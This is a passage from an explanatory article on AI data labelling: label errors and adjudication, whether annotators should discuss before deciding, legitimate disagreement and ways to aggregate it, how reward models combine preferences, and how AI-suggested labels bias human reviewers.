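If A is 77%, a is 87%. A perfect model would match 87% of one expert's labels, because the other 13% would be wrong. A score of 95% would be a warning sign, since the model would have to be reproducing some of the expert's mistakes.

Shared errors change this picture. The table compares two invented panels. In the first, each expert is right 87% of the time on every comparison. In the second, a fifth of the comparisons mislead most experts, so that 87% of them choose the wrong answer:

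| | No misleading comparisons | A fifth are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert matches one expert's label | 77% | 77% |
| A perfect model matches one expert's label | 87% | 72% |
| Another expert matches a majority of three | 83% | 83% |
| A perfect model matches a majority of three | 95% | 77% |

The experts' agreement is identical in the two panels, but in the second, a perfect model scores below the human baseline, even with three experts instead of one. Hardy found a real example of hidden bias in ratings of teaching. Some models looked better than human raters on standard measures, but closer tests revealed spurious correlations and racial bias in both models and people.

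A low ceiling can also have several causes, which call for different remedies. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish plain error, ambiguous items, items that can't be labelled from the information given, subjective questions and differences that stem from who the annotators are. Baig and colleagues found several of these in the recorded discussions in TASTE. They traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, which rereading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

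Adjudicated labels can make a human baseline look too accurate when the people being scored helped set them. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed with each other on 75.6% of items, but matched the adjudicated label about 86% and 90% of the time. The higher figures aren't evidence of greater accuracy, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, the final label has to match one of them. Their average match with it is therefore (75.6% + 100%) / 2, or about 88%, even if the adjudicator chooses at random. A fair human baseline would come from a physician who had no part in setting the label.

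Only evidence from outside the panel can show whether its labels are right. For a scan, that evidence might be a later biopsy, while for a research proposal someone would have to run the experiment.

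## Whether annotators should discuss before they decide

Discussion could help ordinary annotators as it helped the retina specialists, by letting one person point out what the others have missed. Suppose three people label a comment, and only one knows that a phrase in it is a coded insult. A majority vote would label it "fine", but if that person explains the phrase first, all three may answer "offensive".

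Discussion can also spread mistakes. If two annotators are right and the third is wrong but very sure, the third may persuade the others. Annotators may also conform, adopting an answer because others hold it, regardless of why they hold it. The developer then receives three matching wrong labels instead of a 2–1 split, and loses a sign that the item may need an expert. In the hate-speech study, split votes were a good guide to which comments needed one.

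### Following the more confident person

Two people who disagree can't settle the matter by majority vote. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied what they do instead. Participants saw two brief displays of striped patches and said which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When partners disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. Of the four models they compared, this one fitted best:

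s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

It assumes that partners tell each other how confident they are, but nothing more about what they saw. With two people, this amounts to following whoever is more confident. Two equally sensitive partners are 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. But if one partner is only 0.3 times as sensitive as the other, the pair is 0.92 times as sensitive as its better member, because the weaker partner is sometimes more confident and wins disagreements they should lose. The pair is exactly as sensitive as its better member when the ratio between the partners is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

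The experiments matched these predictions. Pairs with similar sensitivity beat their better member. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member. Pairs who could share only their choices gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. Talking helped even when pairs never learned the right answers. This is encouraging for labelling, because developers seldom have right answers to give annotators.

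Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that two people's combined answers can be more accurate than those of the better one, even if the two never talk. In the experiment, 38 people did the same task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then matched them into pairs, adjusted the ratings because some people habitually rate higher than others, and took the more confident person's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Choosing the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

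The same rule lowered accuracy when most people were wrong. Koriat asked people which of two lines or shapes was larger, and included some items chosen because people tend to misjudge them. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, it was right 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member. The less confident answer would have been right 31.9% of the time on those items.

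Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident when the clues that come to mind all support the same answer, and that most people draw on the same clues. Suppose 70% of those clues suggest that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and each person thinks of three at random and follows the majority. Then 78% of people answer "Sydney", and 44% of those people thought only of clues that support it. Of the people who answer "Canberra", only 12.5% thought only of clues that support their answer, so they feel less sure even though they are right.

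The psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked, in comments reported by the British Psychological Society, whether anyone can recognise such items in advance. The "surprisingly popular" method is one attempt to do so, but it depends on people predicting each other's answers well.

Discussion does not always correct these errors, even though partners can exchange reasons as well as confidence. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had 40 pairs of students compare lines, first alone and then together. Half the items were misleading, meaning that most people get them wrong. Individuals were right on 82% of the ordinary items and 33% of the misleading ones. Talking made pairs more accurate on the ordinary items but less accurate on the misleading ones. When pairs settled on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%.

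A second experiment used geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" (it is east) and gave the same pattern. Overall accuracy barely changed in either experiment because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Most labelling tasks presumably contain a smaller share of misleading items, so discussion could help more on average than it did in these experiments.

When partners disagreed about the lines, they chose the more confident person's answer 58% of the time, so confidence was only part of the reason. Koriat acknowledges that groups do well on reasoning problems, where someone with the right answer can prove it to the others. Checking a date or a calculation in a chatbot's answer is more like a reasoning problem, while rating the answer's overall quality is more like judging by eye which line is longer, because no proof is available.

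Keeping the same annotators together may also make their confidence ratings less informative. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that partners' confidence ratings tend to move towards each other over repeated trials. A careful annotator with an overconfident partner could become overconfident too.

### Seeing other people's answers

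Annotators can influence each other without talking, for example if a platform shows them earlier votes. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in groups of 12. The students estimated numbers such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in separate cubicles and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing.

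Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite helps to explain how this can happen:

(average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 180 and two people estimate 100 and 200. Their average, 150, has a squared error of 900. Their individual squared errors average 3,400, and the variance of their estimates is 2,500. If they see each other's answers and move to 140 and 160, their average and its error don't change. Each person is now closer to the average, so the average individual squared error falls to 1,000. But the truth no longer lies between their estimates, and someone who saw only the narrow range would be wrongly confident that the answer is about 150.

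*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start out biased. People shift towards the most common values, so their answers cluster more tightly around a wrong value and look like agreement.

The feedback in the Swiss experiment was also poor, because some students saw ordinary averages that a few wild guesses had pulled up. The average first estimate for the murder question was 838, when the true number was 198. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high guesses, was much closer at 174. Extreme guesses can't skew category labels in this way, but a vote count can still draw people towards a wrong majority.

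### Keeping groups small and separate

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) found a large benefit from discussion. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down estimates for eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

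The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups, since the answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their 5 or 10 members' first estimates. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Groups could drift in different directions, so averaging their answers cancelled out some of the drift. Averaging the revised estimates of five people, each from a different group, was enough to beat the average of everyone's first estimates.

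Exchanging reasons probably helped too. The groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by applying any of seven simple rules to the members' first estimates, including taking the median or giving confident people more weight. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached agreement. The Swiss students may have gained so much less because they could not exchange reasons and all 12 members of a group saw the same information. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* suggests that such results may also conflict because the effect depends on how people's first estimates are spread out.

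Part of the benefit of discussion may have come from extra time. People had only 20 seconds for each individual answer, while the questions they discussed also got an extra minute of thought. Answering again without discussion did little, reducing the crowd's error by less than 3%, but those second answers didn't get the extra minute. A fairer comparison would have given people the same minute to think alone.

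It is unclear how well this carries over to category labels, which can't be averaged like heights. Suppose nine annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote is right 90.1% of the time. If they form three groups of three and each group adopts its majority view, each group is right 78.4% of the time, and a vote of the three groups is right 88.0% of the time. Grouping lowers the final accuracy by about two points if people only conform. Discussion would have to raise each group's accuracy from 78.4% to about 80.5% to make up for this, so even a modest exchange of useful information would be enough.

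### The Delphi procedure

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi procedure in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion with less pressure to conform. It usually works like this:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers, again alone.
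4. The coordinator repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, then combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

The experts don't know who gave which answer, so they can't defer to a senior colleague or a confident speaker, but they can still follow the majority. The rounds in the Swiss experiment were much like a Delphi procedure without the reasons, and they made people more confident without making the group significantly more accurate. The value of a Delphi procedure therefore probably depends more on the reasons than on the repeated answers.

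A developer could adapt the procedure to labels by showing annotators each other's reasons but not how many people chose each label. VariErr's second round worked in much the same way, with annotators judging anonymous reasons. Extra rounds multiply the cost of labeling each item, so they make more sense for a benchmark's answer key than for a large training set.

### Discussing an AI debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared voting with discussion in a task much closer to the supervision of AI systems. They recruited about 690 people online to judge claims about ten areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and kept the responses of 507. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then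 read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and answered again.

Some participants then discussed the question by text chat for 3 to 10 minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Each person then gave a final answer individually. Other participants discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. For the voting results, the researchers formed groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, using the answers they gave before any discussion. In confidence-weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the person's stated confidence, so one person with a confidence of 90 outvotes two people with a confidence of 40 each.

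| Method | Number | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

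The debate itself helped. Among single judges, 20.7% switched to the correct answer and 4.3% switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% while their confidence rose from 57 to 73. The result was similar for judges with strong views about COVID-19, who gained from debate but not from a single adviser.

Voting added less than it appears to in the table, because the single judges and the voting groups are different samples. The groups were drawn from the single judges and everyone who discussed a debate. Across all these people, individual accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after the debate. Majority voting raised this to 62.5%, a gain of about four points and almost exactly the 62.8% expected from three independent people who are each right 58.6% of the time. Confidence weighting got two more groups right out of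 72, both before and after the debate, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

Discussion among people did not measurably improve accuracy. Six of the 127 participants switched to the correct answer and seven switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. With so few changes, the experiment can rule out a large gain in accuracy but not one of four or five points. The small gain after discussion with AI models could also be due to chance.

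One likely reason for the weak result is that participants had little to tell each other. They were unfamiliar with the topics, were not allowed to look anything up, and had all just read the same debate. At the live event, by contrast, each person brought their own knowledge of the subject. Annotators who have different expertise or have read different documents might gain more from talking.

Filtering judgements by confidence made the remaining ones more accurate. In a pool of judgements made after the debate, 61.3% were right. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it only to 75.0% and kept 27.6% of the judgements. Because discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate, developers who filter labels by confidence should use the ratings people gave before they talked.

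The design limits how far these results apply. The researchers balanced the numbers of people who started with correct and incorrect general beliefs about a topic, sometimes by removing responses, so the starting accuracy isn't typical of ordinary annotators. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. One statement they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is debatable because it depends on what counts as an organ. Groups were small and discussions short, and the questions tested knowledge more than multi-step reasoning, where discussion may help more.

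### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models, most often copies of Claude Sonnet 4. To create disagreement, they instructed some judges to start from a correct general belief and others from an incorrect one. In panels of three copies that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. When panels did not have to agree, accuracy hardly changed (50.5% before discussion and 50.0% after).

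These panels showed clear conformity. When the panel had to agree, outnumbered judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When agreement was optional, the rates were 25.1% and 8.2%.

More varied panels did better. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The difference was partly due to which judges changed their answers. In the varied panels, outnumbered judges with a wrong answer corrected it 27.8% of the time, while those with the right answer abandoned it 11.1% of the time. In the panels of copies, the figures were 8.6% and 16.5%.

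Different models may contain different information, so discussion could add more in a varied panel than among copies of one model. But the researchers also gave the judges in varied panels different personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation, and these may explain part of the benefit. They also did not test voting in varied panels, and a simple vote might have improved accuracy as much as discussion did.

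## Tasks on which annotators may rightly disagree

Voting, weighting and discussion are ways of finding the correct label, so they only make sense if there is one. Careful annotators who understand the task can still disagree about whether a joke is offensive or which of two answers gives kinder advice. The majority label then records what most of them think, but a developer can easily mistake it for a fact about the joke or the answers. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold.

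Kraus and Kroll (2025) explain in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how much variation is legitimate depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, different counts mean that someone made a mistake. If they say what an unclear photograph shows, some will reasonably differ even with good guidelines. If they identify sexist language, they must draw on their own beliefs and experience, and several labels may be defensible.

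Stricter guidelines can make people agree on such questions without making the labels useful. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who wanted high agreement on violence in television programmes and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would agree with.

### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 60% of a website's users would find a comment offensive and 40% would not. A majority of three randomly chosen users would label it "offensive" 65% of the time and "fine" 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who answers. If the majority says "offensive", the comment gets the same label as one that offends everybody. The developer also can't use this label alone to apply a different standard later, such as hiding comments from children if a fifth of users object.

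Majority labels also inflate test scores. A model that always predicts the majority label would score 100%, even though 40% of users disagree with its label for this comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) cites an analysis in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when labels from annotators who disagreed with the majority also counted.

When only a few annotators label an item, they may all agree even though a larger group would not. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that new annotators disagreed about 12 items that had unanimous labels and were meant to serve as quality checks.

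### How much disagreement follows background

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and then measured their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how ratings of those five varied with the annotator, where r is a correlation and d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

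| Annotator | Rated the posts as offensive | Rated the posts as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Believes more strongly that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| Values the freedom to say offensive things | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
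| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | not significant |

Beliefs predicted ratings much better than demographic traits did. Racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the differences between people's average ratings of racism, and gender for about 3%. Each average covered five posts, which smooths out one-off variation, so beliefs would predict a single label less well. The associations were weaker in a second study, which had 571 posts, 173 annotators and shorter questionnaires. In that study, politics, gender and race were not significantly associated with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

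The effect of politics also depended on the text. More conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic, so a developer couldn't correct for politics by treating some annotators as stricter overall. Even when such differences are sincere and predictable, they don't automatically belong in the training data. Whether a model should learn from people who see little racism because they hold racist beliefs is a moral question.

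In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans of various ages and ethnic groups to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 raters for poor work, the team had 104 judgements of each conversation. About 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters' majority label differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations, and in most of those the expert had said "unsafe" and the majority "safe".

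Demographic traits explain little of this variation. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single trait, such as age or gender, could explain at most 1.7% of the disagreement about the same item in DICES, and at most 2.6% and 6.2% in two datasets of online comments. Combinations of traits might explain more. Pairs of annotators agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and sharing a demographic group raised that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

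A trait that explains little of the variation in individual labels can still matter for groups. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men find a comment offensive. With equal numbers of each, gender explains only 1% of the variation, but by majority vote a large group of women would label the comment "offensive" and a large group of men would label it "fine". Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained language models to use annotators' backgrounds. The best version was slightly worse at predicting individual labels than models without that information, but its squared error in predicting the whole population's average fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

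An annotator's background may also matter only for certain items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no annotator trait had a reliable effect by itself, but some traits mattered in combination with the wording. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. When Maurer and colleagues divided one dataset's annotators into two similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method shrinks uncertain effects towards zero, so it may miss small real ones. Even so, developers should be wary of assuming that one crowd's demographic pattern will hold for another.

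### Alternatives to a majority label

The simplest alternative is a soft label, which would keep the comment at 60% "offensive" and 40% "fine". The developer can then choose a threshold to suit each use. Soft labels need many labels per item, and they preserve careless answers along with sincere ones. Gordon and colleagues also object that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. The 40% could be a random mix of users or everyone the comment insults.

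*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is designed to remove careless answers while keeping differences between groups. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, it estimates annotators' reliability and the labels together, but it allows each group its own correct label. It keeps both labels when women consistently label an item differently from men, but treats a woman who often differs from the other women as unreliable.

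In simulations, NUTMEG's estimates of reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumed one correct label for everyone. For a group that made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time, but one that made up 10% needed more than 15. With five randomly assigned labels per item, 59% of items would have no label from the smaller group.

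On real data, training on NUTMEG's labels helped models predict how groups judge politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The method assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they tried, so a woman who sincerely disagrees with most other women would look careless. That assumption is far from true in the data Wang and colleagues examined.

Gordon and colleagues model each annotator separately and then let the developer choose whose views count. Their system works like this:

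1. A model learns from the existing labels how each annotator tends to judge comments, much as a film website predicts each viewer's ratings.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men, divided evenly between four ethnic groups.
3. The program picks annotators who fit those seats and predicts how each would rate a new comment.
4. It averages their predicted ratings, repeats the process with other juries of the same composition, and takes the median.

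On a five-point scale, these predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points from an individual's rating, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary model that predicts the same rating for everyone. They were also closer to the average label (0.27 points off rather than 0.41), so modelling individuals helps even a developer who only wants to predict the average.

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the dataset's own mix would have produced. Their choices changed the classification of 14% of comments, though this figure doesn't measure whether the new classifications were better.

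A jury makes explicit whose opinions count, but someone still has to choose the jurors. On a jury of twelve, nine jurors can outvote the three who belong to the group that a comment insults. Choosing jurors by demographic group may also represent opinions poorly, because demographic traits explain little of the disagreement among annotators. The jurors never see the new comment, so the verdict is only a prediction of what they would say.

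Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, say that models of individual annotators generalise poorly to people outside the dataset. One of their methods groups labels by the values expressed in annotators' written reasons, such as compassion or respect for the law. This gets closer to explaining why people disagree, but each label needs a reason, either written by the annotator or inferred by a language model.

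### How reward models combine mixed preferences

An ordinary reward model pools all annotators' choices into one score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often.

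Suppose students ask a chatbot about paying for college, and annotators compare three answers. One leaves out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, one mentions it briefly and one explains it at length. Richer students make up 60% of the annotators and poorer students 40%:

| Answer | Richer students' ranking | Poorer students' ranking | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
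| No mention | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Brief mention | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Long explanation | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

The reward model scores the brief mention highest, although 60% of annotators prefer no mention. The brief mention wins because everyone prefers it to the long explanation. If annotators had compared only "no mention" and the brief mention, "no mention" would have won, so the result depends on which other answers the developer includes.

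Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the richer students pretend to like the brief mention least, its share falls to 40%, the long explanation's share rises to 50%, and "no mention" wins with 60%.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' original example, 80% of users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose each of them loses 1 point of benefit when the grant is mentioned, and each poorer student gains 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but "no mention" wins 80% of comparisons. If poorer students gained only 2 points, the comparisons would be the same, but the average user would lose 0.4 points. No training method can tell these two cases apart using only the choices, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies generally, however much data there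 is.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this way of ranking, the new model preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model. The disagreement in this data came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles disagreement between people with different values.

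### Telling opinion from carelessness

Researchers disagree about how much of this variation is worth keeping. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that developers wrongly treat disagreement as technical noise. They add that workers often give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual one could cost them money. If so, some agreement doesn't reflect what workers actually think. However, the review is thematic and doesn't measure what share of disagreement is sincere.

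There is good evidence that some disagreement on these tasks comes from rater error or poor task design. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of the DICES raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design in the remaining disagreement. A DICES rater was also counted as calling a conversation unsafe after answering "yes" to any of 16 questions, so someone who mistakenly answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time would flag about 15% of harmless conversations. Vague questions can cause disagreement too, as the first attempt at the German hate-speech study suggests.

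Both kinds of disagreement can occur in the same dataset. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. From the start, they disagreed mostly about whether a text was negative or neutral, which makes sense because speakers often criticise indirectly. But agreement also fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches as annotators began to mix up all the labels, which looks more like inattention.

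Asking the same annotators to label the same items again is a more direct test of whether their disagreement reflects stable differences. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of comments. If each repeats 95% of their own labels months later, most of their disagreement reflects stable differences. If each repeats only 72%, they disagree with each other barely more often than with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed research on language data and found that teams rarely report this check.

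Even careful annotators can give unstable labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. Although the expert had designed the labels, kappa between the repeated labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same role one step earlier or later, which looks more like reinterpretation than guessing. The study covers only one person on an unusually open-ended task. Stable labels can also be wrong, since an annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines will repeat the same mistake.

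Annotators' explanations can reveal such misunderstandings. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined the reasons annotators gave for their language-inference labels and found that annotators had often answered different questions about the same item. In about 13% of cases, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently, so matching labels can also hide disagreement.

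Annotators' stated confidence is a poor substitute for their reasons. In the experiment with the 12 supposedly unanimous items, annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the disagreement was between people who each had a clear view. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators' confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed about a text (a correlation of −0.09).

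VariErr's second round combined both checks by having annotators judge their own earlier reasons. Developers could use the results to discard a label if its annotator no longer accepts the reason they gave for it. If the reasons show that people answered different questions, the developer should rewrite the question and collect new labels. A label is worth keeping as a minority view if its annotator still stands by it and the reason fits the question. However, people can invent a plausible reason for a careless label, and collecting reasons takes time, so the method is easier to justify for a test set than for millions of training examples.

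## How AI assistance changes human labels

Careful labelling is slow, so developers often have a model label each item first and ask a human reviewer to accept or correct its suggestion. This method, known as pre-annotation, can cut weeks of work to days, but the reviewer can accept a wrong suggestion (undercorrection) or overrule a right one (overcorrection).

Suppose a model labels 90 of every 100 comments correctly in a task with two labels. A reviewer who catches half of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct labels will, on average, fix 5 labels and spoil 4.5, so accuracy rises only to 90.5%. If the model is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer fixes only 1 label per 100 and spoils 4.9, so accuracy falls to about 94%.

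### Accepting and correcting suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment to test what affects these errors. They recruited 2,784 Americans through the online research platform Prolific and showed each one ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The suggestions were labelled as coming from an AI, but the researchers had written them so that they could control the errors.

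Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct value when they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee. The researchers measured the effects on the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong suggestions.

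The quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference, although Beck and colleagues had expected early impressions to last. People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct value for each one they rejected, so they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The researchers suggest having different people judge the suggestions and correct the wrong ones, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it.

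The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It was worth only 7.5 pence per participant on average, and Beck and colleagues suspect that task difficulty limited accuracy more than effort did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also overruled more correct ones. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. These are only correlations, since the survey measured attitudes people already held.

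The design also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Someone who rejected them all would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all would have scored 43%. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 45% and rejects 10%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would score 74% and the enthusiast 70%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the sceptic would score about 80% and the enthusiast 88%. Sceptics may therefore not be the best reviewers when a model is accurate.

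Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### Explanations that persuade

Models can also explain their suggestions, which might help reviewers spot mistakes. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested this with 124 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read three short news items about the same event and labelled each one left, centre or right. They then saw GPT-4o's label for each item, with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and labelled the item again. The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that AllSides, a media-rating website, gives each item's publisher.

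GPT-4o's labels matched the publisher's leaning on only 49% of the articles. After workers saw the AI's label, the share of their answers that matched the publisher's leaning rose from 68% to 76% on those articles and fell from 26% to 18% on the others. Overall, 19 answers changed to the publisher's leaning and 19 changed away from it, so the share that matched stayed at 46.5%. Yet workers' confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, whether or not GPT-4o's label matched.

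Longer explanations led workers to change more answers, with 37 of 186 changed after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after a single-sentence one. GPT-4o had generated the two versions separately and labelled eight of the 60 articles differently in the two versions, but leaving those articles out barely changed the result.

The publisher's leaning is an imperfect standard for a short extract. Two trained researchers, labelling the articles independently, matched it 90% and 82% of the time. No group of workers reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the extra confidence may come from a second reading. Rereading is unlikely to explain why workers' agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72%.

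### How suggestions make errors match

The workers also agreed more with each other after seeing GPT-4o's labels (Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.28), but their answers came no closer to the publishers' leanings. A developer who checked only agreement would have concluded that the labels had improved. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors are more systematic when annotators start from suggested labels, so agreement can overstate quality.

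Shared suggestions can make a crowd less accurate even when they help each of its members. Suppose annotators working alone are right 85% of the time and make independent errors. They then start seeing suggestions from a model that is right 90% of the time. With its help, each annotator is right on 95% of the items that the model gets right, but on only 40% of those it gets wrong:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
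|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Majority of three | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority of nine | 99.4% | 92.7% |

The model's suggestions raise the accuracy of individual labels by 4.5 percentage points but lower the accuracy of a majority vote among nine annotators by almost seven. With the suggestions, the annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.29, so nine annotators count as fewer than three independent ones. Adding more annotators lowers the majority vote's accuracy towards the model's own 90%, because most annotators accept the model's mistakes.

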